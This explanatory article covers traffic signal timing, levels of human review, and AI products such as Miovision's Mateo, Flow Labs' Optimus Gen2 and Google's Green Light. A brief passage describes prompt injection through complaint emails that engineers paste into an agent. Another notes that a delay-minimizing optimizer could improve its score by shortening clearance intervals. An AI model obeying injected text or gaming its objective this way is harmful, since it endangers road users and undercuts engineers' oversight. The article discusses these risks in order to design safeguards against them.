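# Human Review and Autonomous Action in AI Traffic Signal Control

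## How is a traffic signal timed, and where can a person review the decision?

A traffic signal gives one set of road users the right of way while the others wait, then stops that set and lets another go. Traffic engineers choose the order and length of these turns, often years ahead, and a computer in a roadside cabinet carries out their plan. AI systems have begun to take over parts of the engineers' work. Some search traffic data for intersections that work badly and look for the cause, some propose new timings, and some put new timings into effect. Cities differ in how much of this work they let AI do without a person checking it. Whether a person can check a timing decision depends on how long it lasts, which can be anywhere from seconds to years.

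### The parts of a timing plan

Engineers divide a signal's operation into phases. A phase is a movement, or a set of compatible movements, that gets a green light together, such as northbound and southbound through traffic. For an ordinary four-way intersection where right turns don't need a signal, *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) lists eight movements that do, and eight ways to pair them without a conflict. The cycle length is the time a signal takes to serve all its phases once, and a phase's split is its share of that time. Each signal in a series along a road also has an offset, the delay between the start of the cycle at one signal and at the next. A timing plan consists of the cycle length, splits, offset and phase order. The signal controller, a roadside computer, stores several plans and runs each at a set time of day.

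Other settings protect people, and the amount of traffic has little to do with them. After every green comes a clearance interval, the yellow and all-red time that lets road users leave the intersection before conflicting traffic gets its green. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) publishes much of the standard American guidance on signals, and FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, since replaced by a second edition, has a formula for this interval:

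yellow = t + 1.47v / (2(a + 32.2g))

red clearance = (W + Lv) / 1.47v

Here t is the driver's reaction time (1 second), v the approach speed in miles per hour, a the braking rate (10 feet per second squared), g the slope of the road, W the width of the intersection in feet and Lv the length of a vehicle (20 feet). At 30 mph on a level road, with 70 feet to cross, yellow lasts 3.2 seconds and red clearance 2.0. The formula does not include traffic volume. A program that minimized only vehicle delay could improve its score by shortening these intervals, which is a good reason not to let it change them. Engineers still use judgment in setting them. FHWA reports no consensus on how long red clearance should last, and a Minnesota study found that the drop in crashes after agencies lengthened it had faded in the long run.

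A minimum green keeps a phase from ending before drivers have had time to react to it. FHWA's typical values range from 2–5 seconds for a left turn to 10–15 seconds for through traffic on a fast main road, and a minimum that is too short risks rear-end crashes. Pedestrians need a walk interval, usually 7 seconds or more, to step off the curb, and then a flashing interval long enough to finish crossing. Engineers calculate the flashing interval by dividing the crossing distance by a walking speed, which someone has to choose. An 80-foot street needs 20 seconds at 4 feet per second and 27 seconds at 3 feet per second, so the choice determines how slowly a person can walk and still finish crossing in time.

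### One intersection, worked through

The usual starting point for cycle length is a formula that F. V. Webster derived at Britain's Road Research Laboratory. FHWA's *Signal Timing on a Shoestring*, a guide for agencies with little money, sets it out:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

C is the cycle length in seconds, L is the time lost per cycle while the signal changes between phases, and Y is the sum of the critical flow ratios. A phase's critical flow ratio is the hourly traffic in its busiest lane divided by the number of vehicles that lane could discharge in an hour of continuous green, normally about 1,900.

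Suppose an intersection has two streets and two phases. The busiest lane on the main street carries 760 vehicles an hour and the busiest lane on the cross street carries 570, so the flow ratios are 0.40 and 0.30, and their sum Y is 0.70. FHWA allows 5 seconds of lost time per phase, so L is 10 seconds. The cycle length C is then 20 / 0.30, or about 67 seconds. Subtracting the lost time leaves about 57 seconds of green. Dividing this in proportion to the flow ratios gives the main street about 32 seconds and the cross street about 24.

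The 67-second cycle is a compromise. A short cycle spends too much of the hour changing phases, as the University of Idaho's *Cycle Length Determination* explains, while a long one keeps people waiting for their turn. At any cycle shorter than L / (1 − Y), here 33 seconds, the signal cannot serve all the arriving traffic, and the queues grow for as long as the demand lasts. Webster's cycle is about twice that minimum, which leaves spare capacity for surges. The main street's lane can discharge about 920 vehicles an hour, and 760 arrive. FHWA notes that demand at one location can swing by 20 percent within minutes, and a surge of that size on both streets would bring this signal to about 99 percent of its capacity.

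The formula gives a cycle of 125 seconds if traffic rises 20 percent and 45 seconds if it falls 20 percent, so nobody should rerun it on new counts every few minutes and apply each result automatically. Near capacity, its cycles become impractically long (400 seconds at Y = 0.95), and FHWA advises against using it there. Webster also assumed random vehicle arrivals and fixed signal times, conditions that American streets rarely meet. FHWA treats the result as a starting point and wants timing plans that work across a wide range of demand.

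Pedestrians also need enough time to cross. If the main street is 80 feet wide, people crossing it during the cross street's green need 7 seconds of walk time plus 23 seconds to cross at 3.5 feet per second, or 30 seconds in all. Webster's formula gave that green only 24 seconds. Some agencies count the yellow and red clearance as crossing time, but the green would still need to be 25 seconds. The engineer can lengthen the cross street's green to 30 seconds and keep the two streets in proportion, which gives the main street 40 seconds and makes the cycle 80 seconds. Or the engineer can keep the shorter cycle and have the controller extend the green only when someone presses the button. Both options are defensible, and Webster's formula provides no basis for choosing between them.

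Neighboring signals that work together must share a cycle length or a multiple of it, and the intersection that needs the longest cycle usually sets it for all of them. In FHWA's example, three intersections need 75, 80 and 110 seconds, so all three run at 110. At a crossing with 7 seconds of walk time per cycle, lengthening the cycle from 67 to 110 seconds raises the average wait for pedestrians who arrive at random from about 27 seconds to 48. In exchange, drivers on the main road get a series of green lights.

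The simplest offset between two signals is the distance between them divided by the speed of traffic, so that the second turns green when the platoon of cars from the first arrives. This calculation is sensitive to error. On a 4,000-foot stretch, if an engineer assumes 30 mph and drivers go 35, the green comes 13 seconds late. Changing one offset also alters four traffic flows at once, because cars travel in both directions on both sides of the signal, so a change that looks like an improvement at one intersection can easily make traffic worse at the next.

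### Fixed-time, actuated and adaptive control

Under fixed-time control, the controller repeats the same green times every cycle until a scheduled switch to another plan. FHWA's rule of thumb is at least four plans for each group of signals, covering the morning peak, average day, afternoon peak and evening. Fixed timing suits downtown grids where traffic varies little from one weekday to the next. It needs no detectors, so detector failures don't affect it, but it cannot respond to unexpected changes in traffic, such as when a stadium empties early.

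Actuated control uses detectors, such as wire loops in the pavement, cameras or radar, to register waiting and approaching vehicles. The controller gives a phase its minimum green, then extends it until the gap between vehicles exceeds a set number of seconds. If no such gap appears and somebody is waiting on a conflicting phase, the green ends at a preset maximum, typically 40 to 60 seconds for through traffic on a main road with a limit of 40 mph or less. The controller can skip a phase with no demand. Many signals are semi-actuated, with detectors only on the side street, and stay green on the main road when there is no demand on the side street.

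When a vehicle detector fails, it usually registers a permanent false call, meaning it constantly reports a waiting car. The controller then gives that phase its maximum green in every cycle, even when no car is there. The fault isn't dangerous, but it can continue for months, holding drivers on the main road at a red light while the side street is empty.

Adaptive signal control software continually changes the timings using live detector data, and nobody approves each change. However, Wei and colleagues point out that the adaptive systems in wide use still rely heavily on plans that engineers drew up by hand. They plotted the cycle length at a downtown intersection in Hangzhou, China, through the day and found that it hardly changed, even though the traffic did.

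### How often agencies revisit a plan

Timing plans become outdated as traffic changes, and replacing them to match current traffic is called retiming. FHWA's 2016 fact sheet *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures (ATSPMs)* reports that the United States has more than 330,000 signals, which are typically retimed every three to five years at a cost of about $4,500 per intersection. Older projects in a U.S. Department of Transportation cost database (2007) mostly cost between $2,000 and $3,500. At FHWA's figure, a city with 500 signals would pay $2.25 million to retime them all once.

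The timing plan on a typical street may well be older than the three to five years the guidance allows. FHWA analyzed a national survey in which agencies scored their own practice from 1 to 5, with 5 corresponding to a retiming every three to five years. Only 12 percent gave themselves a 5. Even that interval looks long, since research that FHWA cites alongside the survey recommends retiming every 24 to 30 months. Any fair comparison between software and "the engineer's timing" should therefore account for how old the engineer's timing was.

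People can catch mistakes at several stages of a retiming project. Staff or consultants count the turning vehicles, which FHWA calls the most expensive part of the process. They then group the signals, draft the timing plans and often test them in a computer model. After installation, they observe traffic at the intersections. FHWA describes this step as often critical because it lets staff find splits or offsets that are wrong by a few seconds, but it cautions that such local fixes usually don't account for neighboring intersections.

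After that, signals get less scrutiny. According to the 2016 fact sheet, agencies judged the great majority of signals mainly by complaints from the public. Controllers can now log each change of light and each detector event up to ten times a second, and the National Academies' *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026) describes how operators use these logs to find timing and maintenance faults before anyone complains. AI diagnosis uses this kind of data, and at many intersections the alternative is no regular human examination.

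### What the cabinet prevents

Two devices in the roadside cabinet help prevent a bad instruction from causing a crash. The signal controller sequences the phases so that conflicting movements do not get green together, and it times the minimum greens and clearance intervals that engineers have stored. The conflict monitor is separate hardware, called the malfunction management unit in newer US cabinets (WSDOT, Washington State's transportation department, treats the two names as synonyms).

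*Traffic Signal Program Handbook* (Balke, Sunkari and colleagues, 2023) lists the faults the monitor checks for: voltage on the lights of two conflicting movements, missing voltage where a light should be on, and faulty operating voltage inside the controller. When the monitor detects one, it forces the intersection into a fail-safe state, usually flashing red on every approach. Jefferson County, Colorado, adds in an answer to residents, *Is it possible for two conflicting directions of traffic* (2021), that the signal keeps flashing until a technician can fix the problem. The county also notes that this protection doesn't cover a signal head twisted by strong wind or a collision so that the wrong drivers see its green light, because the wiring still appears normal.

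The monitor reads voltages, so it works the same way whether an engineer, an optimization program or an AI system chose the timings. This matters a good deal to the argument over review, because the cabinet has independent protection against the accident most people would picture first, in which faulty software releases two streams of traffic into each other.

The monitor does not detect bad timing. In the worked example, a cross-street green of 24 seconds for a crossing that takes 30 would not trip it. The controller will hold the phase long enough if its stored pedestrian times are right, but if someone used the wrong crossing width or too fast a walking speed, it will repeat the error every cycle. The monitor would also miss a queue that grows until it blocks the previous intersection, because the voltages would still be normal.

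Hardware also cannot detect a badly chosen priority. Balke and colleagues list a dozen objectives for a signal program, including smooth flow, maximum throughput, queue control, comfort for pedestrians and cyclists, and preferential service for buses or emergency vehicles. Several of these conflict. To manage queues, for instance, an agency may deliberately hold traffic where there is room to store it, delaying those drivers so that others can move. The efficiency measures that Wei and colleagues list are travel time, queue length, stops and throughput, which in practice measure convenience for vehicles. Their account includes pedestrians through a minimum green time. A system can do very well on all four measures and still carry out a policy that the city council would reject in a vote.

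### Levels of authority

How much authority a piece of signal software has depends on where a person stands between its output and the street.

| Authority | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | Flags a problem and a likely cause, such as a failed detector or a split that is too short | Decides whether to act and designs the change |
| Recommend | Proposes specific new settings | Judges, edits and enters them |
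| Deploy after approval | Prepares the change and installs it on acceptance | Accepts or rejects each change by name |
| Act within limits under supervision | Changes timings inside ranges that engineers have set | Sets the ranges, monitors, overrides |
| Act unreviewed | Changes timings | Neither approves nor watches the individual change |

Deployment after approval is often called "human in the loop", and supervised autonomy, where the software acts within limits, is often called "human on the loop".

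The ladder comes from research on remote-controlled machines. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying undersea vehicles at MIT, set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level the human does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then narrows them, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the sixth level it gives the human a limited time to object before it acts. Above that it acts and reports afterwards, and at the tenth it acts and ignores the human. The sixth level matters to anyone who buys signal software because it can look much like approval on a screen. But a system at that level will change the signal if the engineer is away and doesn't object in time, which a system that requires approval won't do.

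*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses a weakness of the single ladder by splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own degree of automation. One city might let software collect every vehicle count and do all of the analysis, but have a technician type in each new split. Another might have engineers choose the plans by hand and let software switch between them. Which city's system is more autonomous depends on the function being compared. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what the human does and can add new coordination work. An engineer who used to design timings and now approves them has a different job, and may not be as good at it.

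Traffic signals have long acted without human review. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human formerly did. An ordinary actuated signal fits this definition. Every minute or so, with nobody watching, it decides whether to end a green now or four seconds from now, and hardly anyone objects. Engineers chose the minimum and maximum green times, the rule between them is simple enough to predict, and the worst the signal can do within those bounds is waste some time. Newer software raises the question of how far that acceptance extends when the bounds are wider and the rule is harder to follow.

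### From single decisions to limits

Engineers could not approve every timing decision in a city of 500 signals if software set the splits afresh in each cycle. A signal with a 90-second cycle completes 40 cycles an hour, so the city would have 20,000 decisions an hour, and more if the end of each phase were counted separately. The US Department of Transportation brochure *Intelligent Transportation Systems for Traffic Signal Control* gives a rule of thumb of one traffic engineer for every 75 to 100 signals. The city would therefore have five to seven engineers, each with roughly one decision a second to approve. Spot checks would hardly help. Reviewing one decision in a hundred, at two minutes each, would occupy nearly seven people full time, and a review finished after the cycle ends is too late to change that cycle's split.

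Timing plans, by contrast, change slowly enough for an engineer to approve each one before deployment. An agency with 500 signals and four plans for each has 2,000 plans, and if it renews them every three years, it handles about 13 a week. At that pace, an engineer can open each plan, check the crossing times and neighboring offsets, and visit the intersection. Approval remains practical even if software drafts plans several times as often as consultants did.

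At some point between 13 decisions a week and 20,000 an hour, a person has to switch from reviewing each decision to reviewing the limits on them. These limits include the shortest and longest green for each phase, the range of permitted cycle lengths, and how much a timing may change from one cycle to the next. They also include clearance intervals and pedestrian times, which the software may not change, and the choice of which road users get priority. In the worked example, a 30-second minimum green for the cross street guarantees the crossing in every cycle, more reliably than a tired operator approving each decision would.

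Wide limits, such as a permitted range of 5 to 120 seconds, offer little protection. Narrow limits can also fail, because a series of permitted decisions can together cause congestion. If the software gives the cross street its 30-second minimum in every cycle from three o'clock to six, it breaks no rule, but the queue may by then reach back through the next intersection. To catch this, staff have to monitor queue lengths and waiting times over hours. They also need a quick way to perform a rollback, the engineers' term for returning the signal to its earlier timing plan.

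## How do systems that wait for an engineer's approval work?

Some AI products for traffic signals draft a new timing plan and wait for an engineer to approve it. Miovision, a traffic-technology company in Ontario, Canada, released three products in 2026 that together cover the whole retiming process. Mateo is an agent, a large language model that can query data and call software tools over several steps. Engineers use it to find out why an intersection works badly. Signal Optimizer computes new timing plans, and Controller Manager installs a plan on the signal controller once an engineer has approved it. Nearly all the published detail about the three products comes from Miovision's own staff and marketing, which is adequate for seeing how the steps fit together but weak evidence of how well they work.

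Kurtis McBride, Miovision's chief executive, told Smart Cities Dive that a typical complaint is about drivers getting stuck at an intersection every afternoon because the green left-turn signal is too short for the traffic.

### Finding the cause

Suppose the signal has a 120-second cycle and the left-turn arrow gets 12 seconds of green. Cars leave a queue about two seconds apart, so six get through each cycle. If seven arrive per cycle, the queue grows by one car every two minutes, and after an hour 30 drivers are waiting in a line about 750 feet long.

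The short green is the most obvious possible cause, but there are others. A detector that misses waiting cars can make the controller end the arrow early. A queue on the street beyond the turn can block drivers even when they have a green. More green time would fix neither problem. According to *Why Agentic AI is the Traffic Engineering Partner You’ve Been Waiting For* (McLeod, 2026), a post by a Miovision marketing director, engineers have traditionally had to tell these causes apart by matching timestamps in hardware logs with video and performance charts, which can take hours for a single complaint. McLeod also cites a survey in which 78 percent of traffic professionals found that modern performance measures take too much time to analyze.

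An engineer using Miovision's Mateo pastes a complaint into a chat window. MobileSyrup's *Canadian-made Mateo AI could help cities solve traffic problems*, written while Miovision was still testing the product, explains that a general language model has learned a lot about traffic engineering from books but has no information about any particular intersection. Miovision supplies that information through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools.

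The connection works through tool calls. Miovision's software gives the model a list of the available tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs. For the left-turn complaint, the model might first output a request for four weeks of that phase's split failures, which are cycles in which the green ended with cars still waiting. The software runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. If the failures cluster between four and six on weekdays, the model might next request the detector's fault history, and then a camera image of the street beyond the turn. After enough rounds, it writes up a likely cause and a suggested fix. According to Rueter in *Miovison Launches AI Agent for Traffic Data and Management*, Miovision used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for analyzing images at launch.

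Mateo also uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of records or documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. Miovision told MobileSyrup that this reduces the risk of inaccurate responses. At Mateo's launch in April, Miovision (2026) added that Mateo's answers cite the original data sources. An engineer can therefore check whether the arrow failed to clear the queue 40 times last month. The citation can't show that a short split was the reason, however, because a model could retrieve every number correctly and still attribute the failures to the split when the cause was a broken detector.

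### Computing a new plan

Miovision's Signal Optimizer calculates the new timings by combining a search method with a conventional traffic model. The language model does not calculate them, although researchers have tried using language models as signal controllers. *Automating the Signal Retiming Lifecycle* (Muresan, 2026), a post by the company's technical lead for data science, gives the most detailed account of Miovision's approach.

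The optimizer first imports the intersection's lane layout, turning counts and current timing plan from Miovision's platform. In an ordinary retiming project, technicians often type these into a desktop program by hand, and Muresan points out that they can easily make mistakes in the tables of phases and splits. The engineer then chooses an objective, such as less delay, better progression along a corridor (more drivers meeting successive greens) or lower fuel consumption, or uses sliders to combine several.

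The search method is a genetic algorithm, which starts with a population of candidate plans, each a list of numbers for the cycle length, splits and offsets. It scores every candidate, discards most of the poor ones, and makes new candidates by combining parts of the good ones and changing a few values at random. It repeats this process, often for hundreds of rounds, until the best score stops improving. A genetic algorithm suits signals because a corridor has too many combinations of settings to try them all. It does not guarantee the best possible plan, and two runs can produce slightly different plans.

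The scores come from a model based on the sixth edition of the *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American reference for estimating delay and capacity. In its simplest form, for a fixed-time signal with no queue left over from earlier, the manual's estimate of average delay per vehicle in seconds is

d = 0.5C(1 − g/C)² / (1 − min(1, X) · g/C) + 900T[(X − 1) + √((X − 1)² + 4X/(cT))]

Here C is the cycle length, g the green time, c the number of vehicles the movement can discharge in an hour, X the demand divided by c, and T the length of the period studied, in hours. The first term covers the ordinary wait for a green light. The second covers random surges and overload, and it grows quickly once X passes 1.

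In the example, the left turn can discharge 180 cars an hour and 210 arrive, so X is 1.17. Over an hour, the formula gives an average delay of 413 seconds, or nearly seven minutes. The oncoming through traffic, which waits while the arrow is green, has two lanes and 50 seconds of green. It can discharge 1,500 cars an hour, but only 1,150 arrive, and their average delay is 34 seconds. One candidate plan might move 4 seconds of green from the through traffic to the arrow. The average left-turn delay then falls to 95 seconds and the average through delay rises to 40. The total delay for all drivers falls from about 35 hours to 18.

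A program that minimized total delay would choose the new split. A city that cared mainly about keeping the main road moving could give more weight to through drivers' delay, but the old split would score better only if that delay counted about ten times as much as turning drivers' delay. Muresan says Signal Optimizer can also include pedestrians and cyclists in the objective, which he describes as uncommon among such tools. Whoever sets the sliders makes a policy choice that the algorithm applies to every candidate.

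Muresan presents the manual's methods as an answer to the complaint that traffic software is a black box. That's fair for the scoring, since an engineer can recalculate the delay of any plan the optimizer produces, as described above. The search is harder to explain. If an engineer asks why the program chose a 114-second cycle when 110 seconds would have done nearly as well, the answer may be that a random change happened to lead there.

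### What the engineer checks

Signal Optimizer shows the current and proposed plans side by side, with four forecasts for each: average delay, the ratio of demand to capacity, level of service (a letter grade from A to F), and the 95th-percentile queue, which is the length the queue should exceed only about one time in twenty. If the left-turn lane holds 10 cars and the forecast queue is 14, the last four will block the through lane even if the average delay is low.

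The engineer can edit the proposal. Before deployment, an engineer must review the changes, check the inputs against the agency's standard practices and write deployment notes, according to *Introducing Miovision® Traffic Optimization* (Muresan, 2026).

Checking the inputs matters most at an intersection like this one. A detector at the stop line counts the cars that get through, and when the queue never clears, fewer cars get through than arrive. In the example, it would register 180 cars an hour although 210 arrive. Given a demand of 180, the optimizer might choose 14 seconds of green and forecast an acceptable average delay of 96 seconds. But 14 seconds is barely enough for 210 cars and leaves no room for a surge, so the real delay would be 177 seconds. Counting cars upstream of the queue avoids the problem. An engineer who has watched the intersection at five o'clock would suspect the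 undercount, but the forecasts would not reveal it because they all use the same wrong count.

The engineer also has to consider factors the model may leave out. Taking 4 seconds from the through green is harmless if the parallel crosswalk needs 30 seconds and still has 46, but it would be a mistake if a nearby school had just asked for more crossing time.

Miovision also checks the settings automatically before deployment. A reporting tool that runs on Mateo compares them with the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (MUTCD), the national standard for American signs and signals, and with the standards of the Institute of Transportation Engineers. The tool flags serious faults, including settings that could send the intersection into flashing red. The language model is therefore involved in both the diagnosis and the final check. Muresan does not explain whether fixed rules or the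 language model makes the comparison. Fixed rules would be better for checking a yellow interval or a minimum green, since a few lines of ordinary code give the same correct answer every time.

### Installing the plan and undoing it

Traditionally, an engineer who finished a plan sent a technician to enter it at the cabinet or transferred it through a central system tied to one manufacturer's equipment. Controller Manager sends it over the network using NTCIP, a set of communication standards that lets equipment from different makers exchange messages. The engineer can save the plan as a draft, compare it with the current one and approve it. The software then writes it to the controller within minutes. Controller Manager works only with certain controllers, and Miovision (2026) tells agencies in a product sheet to ask for the current list.

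Just before writing the plan to the controller, the software compares the controller's stored settings with its own copy to avoid erasing changes that technicians have made in the field. For example, a technician might lengthen a crossing time at the cabinet on Tuesday while the engineer drafts the new plan from Monday's copy. Without the comparison, the new plan would restore the old crossing time, and people might not notice.

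Every deployment then goes into a log that, according to Muresan, nobody can alter afterwards. It records which settings changed, who changed them and when, along with the deployment notes. If the left-turn queue returns in March, the next engineer can see that a colleague added 4 seconds in October and why. The log's value depends on the notes. The software would accept an entry that reads "per optimizer", but the next engineer would learn almost nothing from it about the reason for the change.

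The version history also lets users revert to an earlier version, instantly according to the product page for Miovision's *Controller Manager*. Restoring the file may well be instant, but a coordinated signal usually needs a few cycles to resynchronize with its neighbors after a change of plan, and the queue that built up in the meantime takes longer to clear. Somebody also has to notice that the change was bad. Validation, Miovision's last step, is meant to help by comparing performance before and after the change. For the left turn, engineers would check whether split failures fell over the following weeks and whether they rose for oncoming traffic.

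### Which step could be automated next?

The easiest step to automate is the one between Mateo and Signal Optimizer. Mateo looks through the network for intersections that need new timings. Software could start an optimizer run for each one and leave the drafts in Controller Manager every Monday morning. This would add little risk as long as an engineer still had to approve each draft, but the engineer would have more drafts to review. If the city of 500 signals renewed its plans every year instead of every three, it would have about 38 a week to review.

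Approval would be the next step to automate. The function that writes a plan to the controller already exists, and software doesn't call it unattended mainly because Miovision requires an engineer to sign off. A future version could waive that requirement for small changes, such as moving up to 4 seconds between two phases while leaving clearance intervals and pedestrian times unchanged. A city could then move from approval before deployment to supervised autonomy by changing a setting.

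Miovision's own accounts leave some doubt about how close Mateo is to that point. When McBride told MobileSyrup about the tool connection, one of his examples was "if the customer says update the timing plan, do this." In the same article, the company stressed that final decisions stay with traffic engineers and city staff. Miovision's current product page describes Mateo as having "read-only access", though in a passage about data security, not signal control. These statements are consistent if a request to update a plan only prepares a draft, or if Miovision removed the ability after testing. A buyer should ask Miovision which explanation is correct.

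Whether Mateo can only read data or can also write to a controller matters because the complaints come from the public. Language models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they process, a weakness called prompt injection, and an email that an engineer pastes in from a stranger may contain such instructions. If Mateo can only read data, the worst result is a bad diagnosis. If it can write to a controller, the sign-off has to require something the model cannot supply, such as the engineer's own login. Miovision also has a commercial reason to keep the sign-off, since McBride told MobileSyrup that some customers are still nervous about opening Mateo at all.

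### Flow Labs and Florida's monitor

Flow Labs, based in Scottsdale, Arizona, sells a competing product that uses a different kind of traffic model. Traffic Technology Today reports that Optimus Gen2, released in April 2026, also lets engineers set objectives and returns timing plans with a forecast of their effects. The forecasts come from a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, which Flow Labs trained on observed vehicle movements. The company argues that this keeps its results closer to real traffic than theoretical models do. That may be true, but a learned model is harder for the engineer to review. An engineer can check a delay estimate from the *Highway Capacity Manual* with a calculator, whereas the practical way to check a learned model is to compare its past forecasts with what happened on the street. Flow Labs says its platform covers diagnosis,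 optimization and reports on the benefits, but it doesn't mention sending plans to controllers, so the agency's existing systems presumably do that.

An earlier Flow Labs project shows how misleading the phrase "AI traffic signals" can be. In July 2025, North Carolina's transportation department began using the company's software on 2,500 signals. The software analyzes GPS data from connected vehicles to estimate delays and queues, and engineers decide what to do about them. The signals run the same kind of timing plans as before. According to Smart Cities Dive's *North Carolina installs 2,500 AI-based traffic signals*, the state does not use the software for real-time traffic management. StateScoop's *North Carolina deploys AI-powered traffic signal management software to 2,500 intersections*, however, reports the chief executive's claim that this was the country's largest installation of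 real-time, AI-powered traffic management software.

Florida's Smart Signal Performance Monitor goes further and recommends specific changes, mostly for safety. Abdel-Aty, Islam and colleagues developed it at the University of Central Florida for the state's transportation department and describe it in *Prediction of Safety Opportunities Using Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2025). The system turns controller logs into measures such as red-light running and conflicts between road users, ranks intersections by a combined safety score, and shows its recommendations on a dashboard. It could recommend a head start for pedestrians together with a ban on right turns on red, or a walk signal in every cycle during busy hours, even if no one presses the button.

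The system can help with the left-turn complaint because it chooses between protected turns, which have their own green arrow, and permitted turns, which drivers make through gaps in oncoming traffic. It uses those gaps to estimate how many left turns an hour are possible without an arrow and compares that with the number of drivers turning. Miovision's optimizer, as the company describes it, adjusts splits and phase order but does not choose between turn types, so it would not find that a signal should allow turns both on the arrow and through gaps. At some intersections, allowing both would clear the queue without taking green time from anyone else.

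The Florida system also recommends changes to yellow and red clearance times. It uses a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how the effect of a change varies with local conditions. Software that acts alone should leave these intervals fixed, but the estimates are more defensible as advice to an engineer. Abdel-Aty and colleagues tested the system on June 2024 records from 19 intersections in Seminole County and left connecting it to live data for future work. The test showed that the software could process the records and produce recommendations, but not whether following them would prevent crashes.

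### How much time do they save?

Miovision claims large time savings. In April it said that Mateo could cut the time spent investigating a complaint or alert by up to 95 percent. A month earlier, McLeod had put the saving at up to 90 percent of the time spent on initial diagnosis, and attributed the figure in a footnote to early test results. When Miovision (2026) launched the other two products in May, it claimed a saving of up to 50 percent, but it applied the figure to retiming in one paragraph and to "deployment time" in another, which are different things. All of these figures are a vendor's best cases, and none of the announcements gives a sample size or a method.

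The claimed time savings are also inconsistent. The April announcement describes weeks of analysis shrinking to seconds, but a 95 percent cut in two 40-hour weeks would leave four hours. McBride told Smart Cities Dive that engineers can now fix in 15 minutes what used to take days or a week. Those 15 minutes can't include much time for observing the intersection afterwards.

Customers have said little in public that would help settle the matter. Coquitlam, a city in British Columbia, was one of the main test sites for Mateo. Bernard Tung, who leads the city's traffic systems team, says in Miovision's publicity that the agent has saved "countless hours" of data retrieval and analysis and helps staff respond faster to performance problems. His account is useful because he does the work, but it includes no figures and covers the diagnosis, not the signal timings that followed. A Miovision marketing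 executive told Rueter that Chicago uses Mateo to validate transit data and Detroit uses it to find faulty equipment, such as cameras with dirty lenses, but neither use involves changing a signal.

Flow Labs' claim that Optimus Gen2 reduces retiming from months to minutes has the same weakness. The computer may need only minutes to produce a plan, but an agency would learn more from the time between a complaint and a fix that staff had confirmed on the street, and from the number of diagnoses and plans its engineers rejected or corrected. Neither company's launch announcement includes those numbers. Google's Green Light, which also leaves installation to city engineers, has been around long enough for cities to report what they did with its recommendations.

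## What have cities done with AI timing recommendations?

Green Light is a free Google service that recommends small changes to signal timings. Google launched it publicly in 2023 after trials in several cities. Google Research's *Green Light* puts its current reach at more than 100 cities, though that may include cities where it is available but not yet in use. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) gives the number of participating cities as about 20. In all of them, local engineers decide on each change and enter it themselves.

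### Working out the timings from phones

Google infers a city's signal timing plans from the movements of phones that run Google Maps, after aggregating and anonymizing the data, so it doesn't need the plans from the city. Where cars repeatedly slow down and stop, the model infers that there is an intersection and calculates when its lights change, according to Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* Google says it can infer the cycle length, the splits, the transition time between phases, coordination with neighboring signals and whether the signal responds to detectors.

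Only some cars carry a phone that is sending data, so Google has to combine data from many signal cycles to work out a signal's timing. If a signal repeats every 90 seconds, an analyst could take the time at which each car crossed the stop line, divide it by 90 and keep the remainder. After a few weeks, the northbound remainders might nearly all fall between 5 and 45 seconds and the eastbound ones between 50 and 85, which gives the order and rough length of the greens. This works only if the cycles line up from one day to the next. In a paper summarized on the Green Light page, Google's researchers note that timing plans often start at arbitrary times each day, and describe a model for estimating each day's start.

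Google uses a model of the signal to look for adjustments that would reduce stops and delay. Most are minor, such as moving a few seconds from one phase to another or changing the offset between two signals. *Quantitative Approach for Coordination, at Scale, of Signalized Intersection Pairs* (Haddad, Tur and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google's team chooses an offset for neighboring signals that run on different cycle lengths. The team first uses phone data to estimate travel times and emissions at different offsets, then gives both signals a common cycle and the best offset. If the signals have cycles of 80 and 90 seconds, the offset between them shifts by 10 seconds every cycle, so ordinary traffic already includes examples of many offsets. This is presumably why the method doesn't need a detailed model of queues. The team tested the method in live traffic in Jakarta and compared traffic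 before and after.

### From the dashboard to the street

Each recommendation appears on a dashboard with the traffic trends behind it, and an engineer accepts or rejects it. A typical one might move 5 seconds from phase 1 to phase 3. Google says engineers can make a change in as little as five minutes with their existing tools. That is the time needed to enter the numbers, but checking them against the crosswalks and neighboring signals can take much longer.

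Google then monitors the traffic and posts an impact report a few weeks later, so the company that proposed the change also measures whether it worked. The report covers stops, other effects on vehicle traffic, and estimated emissions, so a change that made pedestrians wait longer could still get a good report.

Google's best-known claim is that Green Light can reduce stops by up to 30 percent and emissions by 10 percent. According to a footnote, the estimates rest on early data averaged from coordinated intersections. An older version of Google Research's *Green Light* page made the same claim when the service covered just over 70 intersections in 14 cities, so the figures don't seem to have been updated as it grew. Partner cities have repeated them in different forms. In its first announcement, the City of Boston (2024) described the 10 percent as an average that cities had experienced,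 while Google now usually calls it a potential reduction.

The emissions figure is also a calculation. Google runs its traffic data through a US Department of Energy model and treats every vehicle as the same type. Even if the result is right for one intersection, smoother traffic may encourage people to drive more. Scientific American also cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that congestion causes only about 2 percent of US transportation emissions. Delay and stops are better measures of what the cities achieved.

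### Boston

Boston has published more than any other Green Light city. In the first five months, Google analyzed hundreds of the city's signals, and engineers assessed each recommendation for safety, feasibility and effectiveness. They had put four recommendations into effect by the 2024 announcement. Stop-and-go traffic fell by more than half at two of the locations.

By May 2025, Boston had changed 114 intersections. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* gives these results for the second phase:

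| Location | Reduction in delay | Reduction in unnecessary stops |
|---|---|---|
| Average of newly retimed intersections | 13.5% | 20% |
| Atlantic Avenue and Richmond Street | 21% | 33% |
| Beacham Street and Maffa Way | 24% | 34% |

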